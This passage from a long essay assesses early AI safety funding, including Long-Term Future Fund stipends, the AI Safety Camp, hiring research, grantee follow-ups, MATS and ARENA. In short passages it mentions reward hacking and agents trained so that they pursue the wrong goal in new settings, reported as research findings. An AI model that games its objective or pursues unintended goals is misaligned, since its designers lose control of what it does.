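The last column shows the break-even point, which is how much good each success must do for the grants to be worth making. Splitting the money lowers it considerably, even when the review wrongly drops a quarter of the best people. But a funder that renews everyone pays the overhead twice and learns nothing useful. If half the successes would have entered the field without help, every figure in the column doubles.

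Even in the best case, then, each success must produce $888,000 worth of good. That is a lot to expect from an additional competent researcher but not from someone who opens up a new line of work, so the argument for stipends depends heavily on the rare recipients who do the latter.

It also depends on the Fund's willingness to refuse a second grant. Habryka warned some recipients that he wouldn't automatically support them again, and he renewed McCaslin's grant after seeing new work. But he recommended the AI Safety Camp's second grant without the closer look he had promised himself. The payout reports list only successful applicants, so readers can't tell how many people were refused a second grant.

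### The argument under the April 2019 report

The April announcement drew more than 180 comments, many about how the managers had chosen people. Several commenters praised its openness, and one found it more informative than a typical report from the charity evaluator GiveWell.

#### Networks

One critic wanted a fund where living near a grantmaker or otherwise knowing one was not "a key part of getting a grant". Habryka answered that he had never dealt directly with about 6 of the 14 recipients he wrote about. He relied on referrals from people he trusted and on applicants' public writing. He cited an applicant recommended by the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he barely knew but whose published judgment he respected. He gave the referral less weight because he didn't know how readily Cowen recommended people.

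This answers the complaint about personal friendship, but only part of the complaint about networks. An applicant still needed to know somebody whose opinion the managers would trust, or to have joined in online discussions that the managers read.

Another commenter worried that the system encouraged people to live in expensive cities where they might meet grantmakers at parties, and believed most of the managers lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. Habryka said he was the only one who did, and that the team had deliberately non-overlapping networks. He rarely went to parties, and judged people by working with them on a problem.

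#### Checking

A more serious criticism was that CEA shouldn't appoint managers who had no time to assess strangers. The critic suggested judging proposals without names, or asking every applicant the same relevant questions about past achievements and plans. Habryka estimated that properly checking 100 applications would take another 250 to 500 hours, or perhaps half that if the managers ruled out about 50 early on. He argued that few people with good judgment could spare that much time, because most had demanding jobs.

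The critic thought it was reasonable for two people to work full time for a month to distribute nearly $1 million. Habryka replied that other funders had even fewer staff relative to the money they gave away. By his estimates, Open Philanthropy had 15 to 20 people assessing at least $100 million a year, and GiveWell had about 10 for $20 million. But those funders mostly made much larger grants, and it takes far less work per dollar to assess one organization asking for $1 million than forty people asking for $25,000 each.

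Someone else proposed spending about 5 percent of the Fund's money, or about $46,000 for the April round, on a permanent secretariat to answer questions, follow up with applicants and remove unsuitable applications. Habryka had also considered hiring part-time help but wasn't sure who would manage them. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020), the two managers who joined that year were meant to help it evaluate grants more carefully, so the Fund eventually accepted part of the criticism.

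#### Unusual grants

The $28,000 for copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* drew some of the strongest objections. One critic calculated that each copy cost $43 and argued that a link to a free talk by the philosopher Peter Singer might do more to interest olympiad contestants in effective altruism. The critic also thought that the explanation would make a newcomer doubt that the movement cared about evidence. Mikhail Yagudin, who had applied for the money, said that his team had promised the organizers nothing and would provide the books only if it found a sponsor.

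A more favorable commenter judged that 20 of the Fund's 23 recommendations, worth $673,150, were for projects that individual donors and large foundations would otherwise have missed. Without four that several readers had questioned, 16 remained, worth $535,150. The count is too generous because it assumes that nobody else would have paid for a small project, yet a private donor soon paid for Yagudin's books.

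Some readers worried that harsh criticism would discourage managers from explaining themselves. Others replied that grantmakers couldn't improve without it. Habryka said he was happy with the discussion overall and encouraged people to share their first reactions as long as they separated their observations from their conclusions.

### What research on hiring suggests

Employers also have to predict how people will perform, and psychologists have compared employers' methods for decades. A study can usually measure performance only among people the employer hired, so researchers adjust the results to estimate how well a method would work among all applicants. In their 2022 review, *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues argued that earlier reviews had often adjusted too much and made many methods look better than they were.

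The table gives their estimates for three methods. The figure for references comes from an older paper, Schmidt and Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), and may be too high. A correlation of 0 means a method predicts nothing, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The last column converts each correlation into a probability, assuming scores and performance follow bell curves. Choosing at random would give 50 percent.

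| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that someone who scores in the top half performs in the top half |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample (a test using tasks from the job) | 0.33 | 61% |
| Reference check | 0.26 | 58% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

Habryka believed that work tests predicted performance much better than interviews. These figures support his view when the interviews are free conversations, like those used for Zhu's grants, but not when they are structured. CEA's ten-minute interviews in 2017 were closer to structured interviews.

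The results carry over to grants only roughly. Most of the studies concern ordinary jobs, where a supervisor sets the tasks and rates the work, but a grantee often had to choose a question and work on it alone. The correlations also describe performance across the whole range, while the case for stipends depends on a few exceptional people. A method that predicts fairly well on average might miss them. Work samples are difficult to use with beginners, who may need the grant to learn the work. The AI Safety Research Program partly solved this by asking for a written research proposal, which a beginner could attempt.

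References may be more useful in alignment than in ordinary hiring, since the referee has sometimes supervised the applicant on the same kind of research, whereas a former employer knows how they did a different job. But there were so few possible referees that one person's mistaken opinion could influence several grants.

Still, the research supports the critic who asked for a more systematic process. Asking each of fifty applicants the same questions for half an hour would have taken 25 hours, plus time for preparation and scoring. That is far less than the 125 to 250 hours that Habryka's estimate implies for the same number of people, and it would have given applicants without contacts a way to be heard. Written scores would also have let the managers check later which answers had predicted good work, though only among the people they funded, unless they also followed up with some they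 had rejected.

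## What became of the grantees and camp participants

The Fund's managers explained each grant when they made it. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere looked up what recipients from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had done since. They had had at least two years to produce something. The review leaves out Joar Skalse, John Wentworth and Vojtěch Kovařík, who received their grants later.

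### Sempere's review

Ozzie Gooen suggested the project, partly to see how much an outsider could find out without contacting many people. Sempere briefly searched for each recipient on Google, LessWrong and the EA Forum, then put the grant into one of five classes.

| Outcome | Grants | Money | Share of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | 18% |
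| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | 14% |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | 36% |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 | 100% |

He skipped another five grants, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He judged the rest by whether they had achieved their stated purpose, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed. A small project that went to plan could therefore rank above an ambitious one that did more good but fell short of its aims.

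The six grants in the last class received more than a third of the money. Sempere was at first inclined to treat silence as failure, but when he followed up on some grants, he found that recipients had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. The share of the 23 grants that did at least as well as expected therefore ranges from 48 percent, if all six failed, to 74 percent, if all six succeeded.

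Sempere spoke of a 30 to 40 percent success rate, which part of him found disappointing. His table supports that range only if the five skipped grants are counted. On that basis, 11 of 28 grants succeeded (39 percent), and they received 33 percent of the money. Among the 17 grants he could classify, the success rate was 65 percent.

The review is weak evidence about stipends because, by Sempere's count, it included only one upskilling grant. He told a reader that conferences and workshops had generally delivered what they promised, and that most people pursuing their own research had done visibly well. Those who hadn't seemed to him to have had vaguer plans, though he recognized that he might be calling the plans vague because they had failed.

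People who had already done the kind of work they applied to do were significantly more successful. A colleague who read the full review noticed the same pattern and found few surprises. The pattern supports Oliver Habryka's decision to give weight to Alex Turner's textbook reviews. But Sempere looked for public output, so people who already published were easier to find and to count as successes. He also saw drawbacks in requiring people to work unpaid before they can get funding.

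#### The two published examples

Sempere published assessments of only two grants, neither of them for self-study. One was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles to make videos about alignment. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, or perhaps 30 cents after sharing the credit with Miles's other supporters. He classed the grant as more successful than expected, although he couldn't tell whether the videos had led anyone to become a researcher or a donor.

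The other grant was $50,000 for Kocherga, a community center in Moscow. Its organizer told Sempere that the money had kept the center open until 2020, after which it supported itself and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected, though he found it hard to judge without knowing Russian and relied mostly on the organizer's account.

He shared the full version with some of the Fund's managers, and a few found it at least somewhat useful. He did not publish it because recipients might find a public evaluation unfair or stressful, and he thought most of them had taken sensible risks even if they failed. He also called his judgments "fairly speculative" and worried that a mistake could disproportionately harm the person evaluated. At least one 2019 recipient was happy for him to publish their evaluation.

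#### Too many failures or too few?

The executive director of EA Funds welcomed the review and encouraged others to write more reviews. A commenter suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that received enough votes on the forum, whatever its conclusion.

Another commenter had the opposite reaction to Sempere's and worried that so many successes meant the Fund was too cautious. Suppose a safe project is worth 1, while a risky project has a one in ten chance of being worth 20 and is otherwise worth nothing. The risky project is worth 2 on average, so a fund that backed only risky projects would fail about 90 percent of the time but still do twice as much good, on average, as one that backed only safe projects.

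Sempere doubted that real grants were so all-or-nothing. He expected a promising project to have some partial successes, so repeated failures would lower his opinion of it. His five classes don't measure how much good each grant did, so they can't settle the argument. One commenter pointed out that 99 percent of the value could have come from a single grant, possibly one that had disappointed him. Sempere agreed, and said this was one of the things he liked least about the review.

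### Recipients with public careers

Some recipients have since become well known in the field:

- **Alex Turner** joined Google DeepMind as a research scientist after his doctorate. He moved from impact measures to steering language models by adjusting their internal activity while they run.
- **Joar Skalse** stayed at Oxford for a doctorate on the theory of reward learning, which asks what a system can infer about people's goals from their behavior. He was the first author of a 2022 paper that formally defined reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its official objective by doing something its designers didn't want. David Krueger, who had agreed to guide Joe Collman, was a co-author.
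- **John Wentworth** has continued to work independently on abstraction, the subject of his application, more recently with David Lorell.
- **Vojtěch Kovařík** went on to study game theory at Carnegie Mellon University. With Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, he examined what happens when one player can simulate another, as people might do with an AI system before deciding whether to trust it.

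The three people CEA gave study or early research grants in 2017 also did well. Girish Sastry worked on policy research at OpenAI, Zac Kenton joined DeepMind's safety researchers, and Jade Leung became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. If even one of them would otherwise have left the field, these small grants were a very good use of the money. But Kenton, for example, was already going to a leading machine learning institute when CEA supported him.

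Several of these people also attended the AI Safety Camp. Skalse was on the Safe AF team that formed for the first camp, more than a year before his grant. Kovařík worked on AI safety via debate with a team from the Madrid camp in 2019. Collman took part in the online camp in 2020, after his grant, and continued working with two teammates after the camp ended.

Many other recipients are private people who have published little. Someone who used a stipend to learn programming and then took an ordinary job may have spent the money well, and so may someone who found that research didn't suit them.

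### What the camp counted

In a 2025 appeal for donations, the AI Safety Camp reported that its alumni had taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded 10 organizations, counting only the positions it knew about. Its list contains 29 ordinary jobs, so the 43 apparently include most of the founders. The list also names internships at MIRI, CHAI and DeepMind. The organizers consider the one job at OpenAI harmful and have serious concerns about jobs at the other leading AI companies.

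They also reported $1.4 million in later grants to projects that began at the camp. The first four camps account for $275,000 of this:

| Camp | Project | Later grants |
|---|---|---|
| Gran Canaria, 2018 | Bounded rationality | $30,000 |
| Madrid, 2019 | Modeling Cooperation | $240,000 |
| Online, 2020 | Survey on AI risk scenarios | $5,000 |

The Madrid team alone received almost ten times as much funding as the Fund had given its camp. Other funders thought the project was worth continuing, which is better evidence than a satisfied participant's rating, though they could also have been wrong. The total is less impressive as an outside endorsement because about $179,000 came from the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for some of the camps, and another $305,000 apparently went to a project led by Remmelt Ellen, one of the camp's organizers.

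The strongest research came from the online camp in early 2021. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and their teammates trained agents that stayed competent in a new environment but pursued the wrong goal. In one game, the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the end. This was a real example of the problem that Skalse and his co-authors had illustrated with red doors in 2019. The team's paper appeared in 2022 at ICML, a major machine learning conference, and Miles made a video about it.

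#### Surveys and interviews

The camps collected feedback much too early to ask about careers. The organizers planned a larger survey of past participants for 2019, but one of them later explained that the camp was chronically short of staff and never had time for a proper follow-up study. The organizers could, however, cite a survey by Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, in which the AI Safety Camp ranked first for average usefulness.

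In 2022 an independent alignment researcher interviewed a sample of participants and mentors. He had expected the camp to be mainly a way to impress employers and do research. After the interviews, he thought its most important use was helping people test whether the work suited them, which he weighted at 35 percent, followed by helping them show others what they could do, at 30 percent. He gave the research itself only 15 percent. Some participants decided that alignment research wasn't for them, and he considered this a kind of success. These people don't appear in a list of jobs, although a camp may have saved them years.

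The interviews also weaken Habryka's main criticism from August 2019, that participants received too little mentoring. Most interviewees said their mentors had been useful for occasional advice and proofreading but not crucial. The interviewees may have been poor judges of what they had missed, since few had an attentive supervisor at the camp.

#### The Arb Research assessment

Around the end of 2023, the organizers paid Arb Research, a research consultancy, to assess the camp's impact through surveys and interviews with alumni. Arb's preliminary estimate was one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. At that rate, the Fund's $25,000 grant for the Madrid camp would have produced one or two researchers from 28 participants.

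Critics doubted that Arb, a paid evaluator, would publish bad news about its client, the AI Safety Camp. The organizers replied that they had asked for an honest assessment and didn't expect to hire Arb again, though one of them agreed that commissioned evaluators rarely dare to speak up. Arb had put Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, in charge of the work. But the camp counts both of Arb's founders as alumni and lists Arb among the organizations that grew out of its conversations.

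Another objection was that counting researchers hides large differences in the value of their research. The critic wanted to add up the work alumni had gone on to produce but didn't have time. An organizer agreed that the best alumni mattered most and had asked Arb to interview them about how much the camp had helped. Those interviews could show how a few careers began but would leave out equally successful people who never attended.

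Habryka recommended that the Fund not support the 2023 camp, because he was excited about only a small fraction of the project leaders. He still felt pretty good about the Fund's earlier grants to the camp and was much more confident about them than he had been in August 2019, though he didn't say which results had persuaded him.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Skalse's career is hard to credit to any one program. He was already committed to AI safety and had worked with both the camp and MIRI before the Fund supported him. All three could list him as a success, so a donor who added up their lists would count him three times.

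Nearly everyone funded in this period was already moving toward the field, and funders looked for such people. Adam Shimi, one of Collman's teammates at the 2020 camp, was already working on his topic when he applied, and the organizers noted in the camp's list of results that he would probably have written about as many posts without the camp. Simple before-and-after counts also don't show how many people would have entered the field anyway. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, found that the number of its 2022 participants working in the field rose from 18 to 123 out of 342, but some of the 105 newcomers would have made the move without a course.

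Recipients can only guess what they would have done without the stipend or camp. One camp alumnus guessed that he would have entered the field at least a year later. If he is right, the camp added at least a year of work, and crediting it with his whole career would greatly exaggerate its effect. Another alumnus, from the 2022 camp, thought there was a good chance they would never have become a safety researcher otherwise. People who think a camp helped them also have more reason to answer a survey than those who left the field.

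Missing answers can also leave successes uncounted. The same 2022 participant had received a follow-up grant from the Fund with teammates, and recalled that the camp had no record of it until the participant wrote to an organizer.

#### Applicants on either side of the line

A better test would compare the later careers of applicants who just got funding and those who just missed out. The two groups should have similar ability and commitment, so a large difference would probably come from the money. Agarwal and Gaule used this method on olympiad contestants who narrowly won or missed a medal.

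CEA ranked the finalists in the first round of EA Grants, so an evaluator could compare the lowest-ranked recipients with the highest-ranked finalists who weren't funded. The Fund's managers could have made the same comparison using their April 2019 scores. The evaluator would need to search equally hard for both groups, because recipients are more likely to answer a funder's emails.

The main difficulty is the small number of applicants. Suppose half of the applicants just above the funding line are working on AI safety three years later, compared with 30 percent of those just below. A study would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. The Fund received almost 100 applications in the April round, so the study would have had to combine several rounds. Some rejected applicants would also have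 found money elsewhere, perhaps from Open Philanthropy. The comparison would then measure the value of this grant over the next best source of money.

The camps rejected too few people for this method to work well, but another possible comparison group was the roughly 30 people who were accepted to the first four camps and then didn't take part. They had passed the same selection as the participants, and the organizers already had their names. Some may have dropped out because they lost interest and others because they found a job, so the comparison could mislead in either direction. It would still be more informative than a list of participants' jobs.

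In future rounds, a funder could choose by lottery among the applicants it found hardest to separate. It would lose little, since it had no strong reason to prefer one to another, and random selection would make the funded and unfunded groups comparable. The lottery would measure the effect of funding on borderline applicants. It would be much less informative about rare exceptional researchers, because a group of 90 might contain one or none.

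## What later mentorship programs kept and what they changed

ML Alignment Theory Scholars (MATS) began with a pilot in late 2021, in which about five newcomers did research under Evan Hubinger, first author on the learned optimization paper that Joar Skalse had helped write. By the summer of 2026, MATS was taking about 120 people at a time. Two other programs also took over parts of what the early funders had tried. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) teaches machine learning, and the AI Safety Camp still exists in a very different form.

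### MATS

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) ran the pilot and chose its scholars in stages. It asked the mentors of AGI Safety Fundamentals, a reading course based in Cambridge, to name promising participants, and interviewed those they named. It then paid participants to work ten hours a week for six weeks, going through Hubinger's reading list and each rewriting and extending an existing piece of alignment research. Hubinger read the results and decided who could spend the next two months on a problem from his own list.

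This was a much better test than most of the 2019 grantees had faced. Hubinger could judge a finished piece of writing that had taken up to 60 hours, at the cost of a short part-time stipend.

MATS's *Summer 2022* describes the program's first full-scale cohort, which had 31 fellows and seven mentors and ran online for five weeks, then in Berkeley for eight. MATS's *Summer 2026* reports 120 fellows and 100 mentors in that summer's cohort. MATS also scheduled its first autumn cohort for September 28 to December 4, 2026, as part of a move to three cohorts a year.

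#### How mentors choose fellows

Applicants to MATS first pick broad tracks, such as empirical research, theory or policy. Those who get through apply to "streams", in which one or more mentors offer projects on a shared research agenda. Mentors can set their own tests. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, asks applicants to spend ten hours on a small research project and present what they find. Ryan Kidd, one of the program's two executive directors, said in a January 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that MATS likes such tests best because they are closest to the real work.

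An unsigned analysis of selection data from MATS (2026) covers the summer 2026 round. About 2,200 people applied, and a language model graded the first screening. In the second stage, a language model also graded applicants to the empirical track against rubrics, which produced a combined score for research skills, technical ability and soft skills. About 600 people reached the third stage, where the streams ranked them. MATS then made about 120 offers, to roughly 5 percent of applicants.

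CEA had also combined several scores in 2017, but it never found out whether they predicted good work. MATS could compare applications with the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. In three earlier cohorts, the information in the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in those ratings. Scores on a commercial coding test predicted who got in but were almost unrelated to their mentors' later ratings. The analysis recommends dropping the test or giving it less weight.

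These figures probably understate how useful the applications were. Mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted, who presumably had fairly similar test scores because admission required good ones. Still, MATS predicts performance rather poorly even with thousands of applicants, custom tests and several years of data. The Fund's volunteer managers, with a written form and a few references, are unlikely to have done much better.

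#### Money, supervision and the extension

MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists a stipend of $1,250 a week, or $15,000 over twelve weeks, along with lunches and dinners, housing or a housing stipend, and $2,000 a week for computing. Like the people the Fund paid in 2019, fellows are not employees.

Fellows can expect at least an hour a week with a mentor. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps them plan, deal with obstacles and apply for grants. Fellows submit a research plan about halfway through and usually present their results at the end.

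Fellows can then apply for another 6 to 12 months of funded research, and MATS has recently accepted about 80 percent of those who do. Mentors are less involved in this phase. According to *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, fellows in one such phase were very happy with the program, and many had wanted to continue because their research was only starting to gain momentum after ten weeks. Some struggled with motivation and productivity, even though they had already proved themselves and still had a research manager.

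#### What became of the fellows

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that 80 percent of 446 former fellows had permanent jobs in AI safety, counting some independent researchers who lived on grants. By September 2026, MATS had counted 631 participants since 2021 and reported that 75 percent of alumni worked in the field. It also credited them with more than 220 research papers.

These are high rates for any training program, but MATS accepts one applicant in twenty, and many of those it accepts would have done well elsewhere. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, an earlier survey of alumni, 78 percent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. That figure is hard to interpret because almost any author could say "possibly."

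### ARENA and the new AI Safety Camp

ARENA offers a course for the kind of study that Orpheus Lummis had planned to do alone in 2019. Participants solve programming exercises in pairs, with help from teaching assistants, and build language models and reinforcement learning systems piece by piece. According to the Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, the course runs for five weeks in London and includes help with housing and travel. The exercises are free online, so someone studying alone no longer has to design a curriculum.

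ARENA can show whether a person learns quickly and writes working code. It shows less about whether they can choose a good research question, because the staff choose the exercises.

The AI Safety Camp moved toward projects with a clear owner. At Gran Canaria, the organizers tried to choose participants, form teams and pick topics all at once. Now a research lead proposes a project, the organizers decide whether to accept it, and the lead chooses a team from the applicants. The camp takes place online over about three months. In its 2025 funding appeal, the camp planned for 25 to 40 projects, depending on how much it raised. If it could afford stipends, leads would get $1,500 and team members $1,000, but only if they said the money would help their work.

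With full stipends, the camp expected to support more than 150 people on $300,000 plus some money left over from earlier years, or roughly $2,000 each. A MATS fellow receives that much in less than two weeks, not counting housing or computing. In a comment on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, one person who had attended both said MATS had affected them more, which they thought unsurprising for a full-time, in-person program. They still considered the camp good value because it was so cheap.

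The table compares the programs with the grants and camps of 2018 and 2019.

| Program | Who selects | Evidence | Who supervises | How long support lasts | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund stipends, 2019 | Volunteer fund managers | Written application, references, public work, personal knowledge | Often nobody | A few months to a year or more | A new application to the Fund |
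| Early camps, 2018–19 | Volunteer organizers | Application and interview | Teammates, with occasional advice from researchers | About ten days of room and board | Teams look for their own funding |
| MATS, 2026 | Mentors, after a central screening | Application, references, work tests, sometimes coding tests or interviews | A mentor and a research manager, usually weekly | 10 to 12 weeks | A funded extension of 6 to 12 months for most who apply |
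| ARENA | Course staff | Application, coding test, interview | Teaching assistants | About five weeks | Participants apply for jobs or research programs |
| AI Safety Camp, 2025 | Organizers choose projects, leads choose teams | Project proposals from leads, applications from team members | The research lead | About three months, with a small stipend if funds allow | Teams look for their own funding |

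### Did the new programs fix the shortage of mentors?

Habryka and the camp's organizers complained in 2018 and 2019 that newcomers got too little mentoring. They were right, but anyone who tried to enter the field could have noticed the same problem, so their complaints don't show that later founders learned of it from them.

MATS gives its fellows much steadier supervision than the early camps could. An hour of supervision a week adds up to 10 to 12 hours over a cohort, which is modest but more than the first camp's organizers had hoped to get from an advisor. MATS mentors also pick their fellows and often the projects, so they have a personal interest in the results. MATS had more than four fellows per mentor in the summer of 2022 and close to one per mentor in 2026, though many mentors share fellows.

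Better organization was only part of the reason. The field had several times as many researchers as in 2018, and groups such as Anthropic and Redwood Research were growing. These groups could use MATS to watch possible recruits work for three months, which gave their staff a reason to supervise that busy academics in 2018 lacked.

The great majority of applicants still get no mentor. Kidd once put MATS's acceptance rate at about 15 percent and said the program was already turning down very capable researchers and engineers. By January 2026 the rate was 4 or 5 percent. He told The Cognitive Revolution that applications were growing by 40 to 70 percent a year, while the field was growing by about 25 percent.

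MATS is also not designed for the same beginners. It doesn't require experience in AI safety, but Kidd said that earlier research and a strong reference were among the most important things an applicant could offer, and that fellows with research experience did much better on average. Someone like Stag Lynn, with an olympiad medal and a record of volunteering, would probably have had trouble getting in. They might now take a reading course, ARENA or the AI Safety Camp first. This route is longer than any in 2019, but at each stage the applicant can produce work for the next program to judge.

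### How much the programs owe to the early grants

The 2025 AI Safety Camp is a continuation of the first one. Two of its founders, Linda Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen, were still involved. The evidence for MATS and ARENA is more mixed.

#### Founders and funders

Kidd, who took part in the MATS pilot and joined the staff afterwards, credited Victor Warlop and Oliver Zhang with founding the program. None of the three received a grant from the Fund in 2018 or 2019. In its announcement, SERI said the program aimed to help people get from a reading group to a job in alignment. SERI thanked Open Philanthropy there and didn't mention the camps or the earlier stipends.

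The Long-Term Future Fund did help to pay for MATS. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *April 2023*, list three grants from 2022:

- $3,600 to Zhang for running a mentorship program with Hubinger;
- $27,000 to Warlop for managing the first two rounds, paid after he had done the work;
- $316,000 for the summer program.

Open Philanthropy had already provided $195,000 for the first program, and its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records another $1,008,127 for the second cohort. It also gave $457,380 for an extension in London. The last two grants total almost five times the Fund's $316,000 grant. Asya Bergal, who first evaluated that grant, joined the Fund only in 2020, so the decision to make it is weak evidence that the Fund's 2019 managers were carrying out a longer plan.

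#### Mentors

The early grants more clearly affected who was available to teach. John Wentworth, whom the Fund had supported in November 2019 after his summer at MIRI, was one of the seven MATS mentors in the summer of 2022. By that October, SERI listed 17 mentors for the next cohort, including Wentworth and Alex Turner. Three others, Stuart Armstrong, Owain Evans and Victoria Krakovna, had commented on research proposals for the first AI Safety Camp.

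Turner and Wentworth might well have become researchers without the Fund, so it doesn't deserve all the credit for their later teaching. But their careers show how a stipend for one newcomer can eventually help many others. Thomas Larsen, for example, worked with Wentworth at MATS in 2022, then became a guest manager at the Fund and evaluated applications.

ARENA has a similar connection, though the support its founder received was not for a course. Callum McDougall, who founded ARENA, was on a team at the sixth AI Safety Camp that studied why neural networks develop separate parts for separate tasks. In May 2022 the Fund gave him and two teammates $125,000 to continue that research.

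#### Similar features

Some similarities are much weaker evidence of influence. The 2022 MATS cohort prepared online before meeting in person, as the first camp had done, and the MATS extension lets a funder see some work before paying for more, as the Fund did with Tegan McCaslin. But universities and companies have long used internships, trial periods and staged funding, so there is no reason to assume MATS took these ideas from the camps or the Fund without a founder's account of doing so. The direct evidence is that the early grants provided some of the people and a minority of the money. Judging by how MATS found its first scholars, its closest predecessor was a reading course.

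### Individual stipends after 2019

The Long-Term Future Fund kept paying people to study alone. In its report *April 2020* (2020), Habryka explained a $40,000 grant to Tushant Jha for research, upskilling and a career transition. Jha had published little, and Habryka relied mostly on strong references and a few conversations, much as he had in 2019. He also wrote that he was spending less time on the Fund because he had become less excited about what it could add.

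In April 2019, the Fund recommended 23 grants out of almost 100 applications. Bergal and colleagues reported 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, when the Fund accepted 37.4 percent of applications, or half of those it didn't reject at first glance. Applications rose from about 35 a month in late 2021 to 90 a month in early 2023.

The grants for upskilling varied widely:

| Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
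|---|---|---|
| Amrita Nair | Three months of study to test personal fit | $1,000 |
| Viktoria Malyasova | Study before starting MATS | $4,400 |
| Samuel Nellessen | Six months of self-study in machine learning | $4,524 |
| Brian Porter | A year of research and study to move from philosophy to alignment | $60,000 |
| Chu Chen | A year of upskilling in technical alignment | $96,000 |
| Anonymous | A year of upskilling before looking for a job | $110,000 |

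The Fund had clearly dropped its old minimum of $10,000, and Nair's case shows why that was sensible. The Fund first risked only $1,000 to find out whether she wanted to continue. Seven months later, it gave her another $5,000 to work on an experiment that Hubinger had proposed.

Outsiders learned much less about these decisions than they had in 2019. The managers explained only 15 of the 327 grants at any length, and none of the 15 was mainly for study, so outsiders can't tell why they paid someone $110,000 for a year of upskilling. Many recipients in the public list are anonymous, and another 52 asked the Fund to leave them out of the report.

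Funding tightened at the end of 2022. The Fund raised its standard for grants, and by its own scores, under the new standard it would have refused 28 percent of those it had made earlier that year. By July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, about a month's spending, and had put on hold the weakest 40 percent of the grants that met the new standard. It was still supporting individuals in January 2026, when Kidd named it as a funding source for former MATS fellows working independently, though he didn't say how many it supported.

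#### Why pay someone to work alone?

A stipend can fit around a person's life more easily than a program with fixed dates and places. Jha had won a place in a research program at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford but couldn't take part because of immigration delays. People with children, an unfinished degree or a home far from Berkeley and London face similar obstacles. Nellessen's six months cost less than four weeks of the current MATS stipend, so a small grant can be very good value for someone with low expenses.

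Stipends can also pay for research that no mentor has proposed. MATS fellows often have real freedom, but they must first persuade a mentor to take them, and some mentors assign the project. Turner's research is the best example of what selection by mentors could miss. In 2023 Habryka still disagreed with most of the directions Turner had chosen, yet he considered the Fund's grants to Turner probably among the best it had made in recent years. Habryka had expected Turner's approach to fail, but it produced more than he had thought possible, and he especially wanted to reward work that showed he had been partly wrong. This argument for stipends is strongest for people who already have their own ideas, and it does little to justify a year of general study.

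Programs also create a need for stipends. Bergal and colleagues list at least seven grants, totaling $461,480, for people to continue work they had begun at MATS. That was more than the Fund had given MATS itself. A fellowship leads less naturally to a supervised job than an internship does, so someone with a promising project may need a few months of income before an organization hires them.

#### Why a program or a job is usually better

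Larsen thought that working at an organization was generally more productive than independent research. Other people can catch a mistake early, suggest an easier experiment or tell a researcher to give up on a bad question. Kidd has made a similar case for apprenticeship, arguing that experienced researchers know much that they find hard to write down. Some MATS fellows struggled to stay motivated during the extension, and a beginner alone at home, with even less support, might too.

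Beginners had almost nowhere else to go in 2019, which gave the early funders a good defense of their grants. By 2026, Kidd could list half a dozen research programs besides his own. Solo study is also not always cheaper. Open Philanthropy and the Fund gave about $1.32 million for the summer 2022 cohort, or roughly $43,000 for each of its 31 fellows if all of it was spent on that cohort. Chen and the anonymous recipient each got more than twice that for a year, and their grants didn't include a mentor, office or research manager.

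A funder today can therefore reasonably ask why an applicant can't join a program or take a job first. "I applied and was rejected" is a fair answer from someone who has already shown some ability, because even good applicants often fail to get in. Larsen, for example, recommended $50,000 for six months of independent research by Joseph Bloom, who had reportedly been one of the top three participants in his ARENA course and had already found some of the internal mechanisms of a small AI model. Larsen urged Bloom to apply for jobs but thought he might not get one. Bloom later joined MATS under Nanda and now leads the model transparency team at the British government's AI Security Institute.
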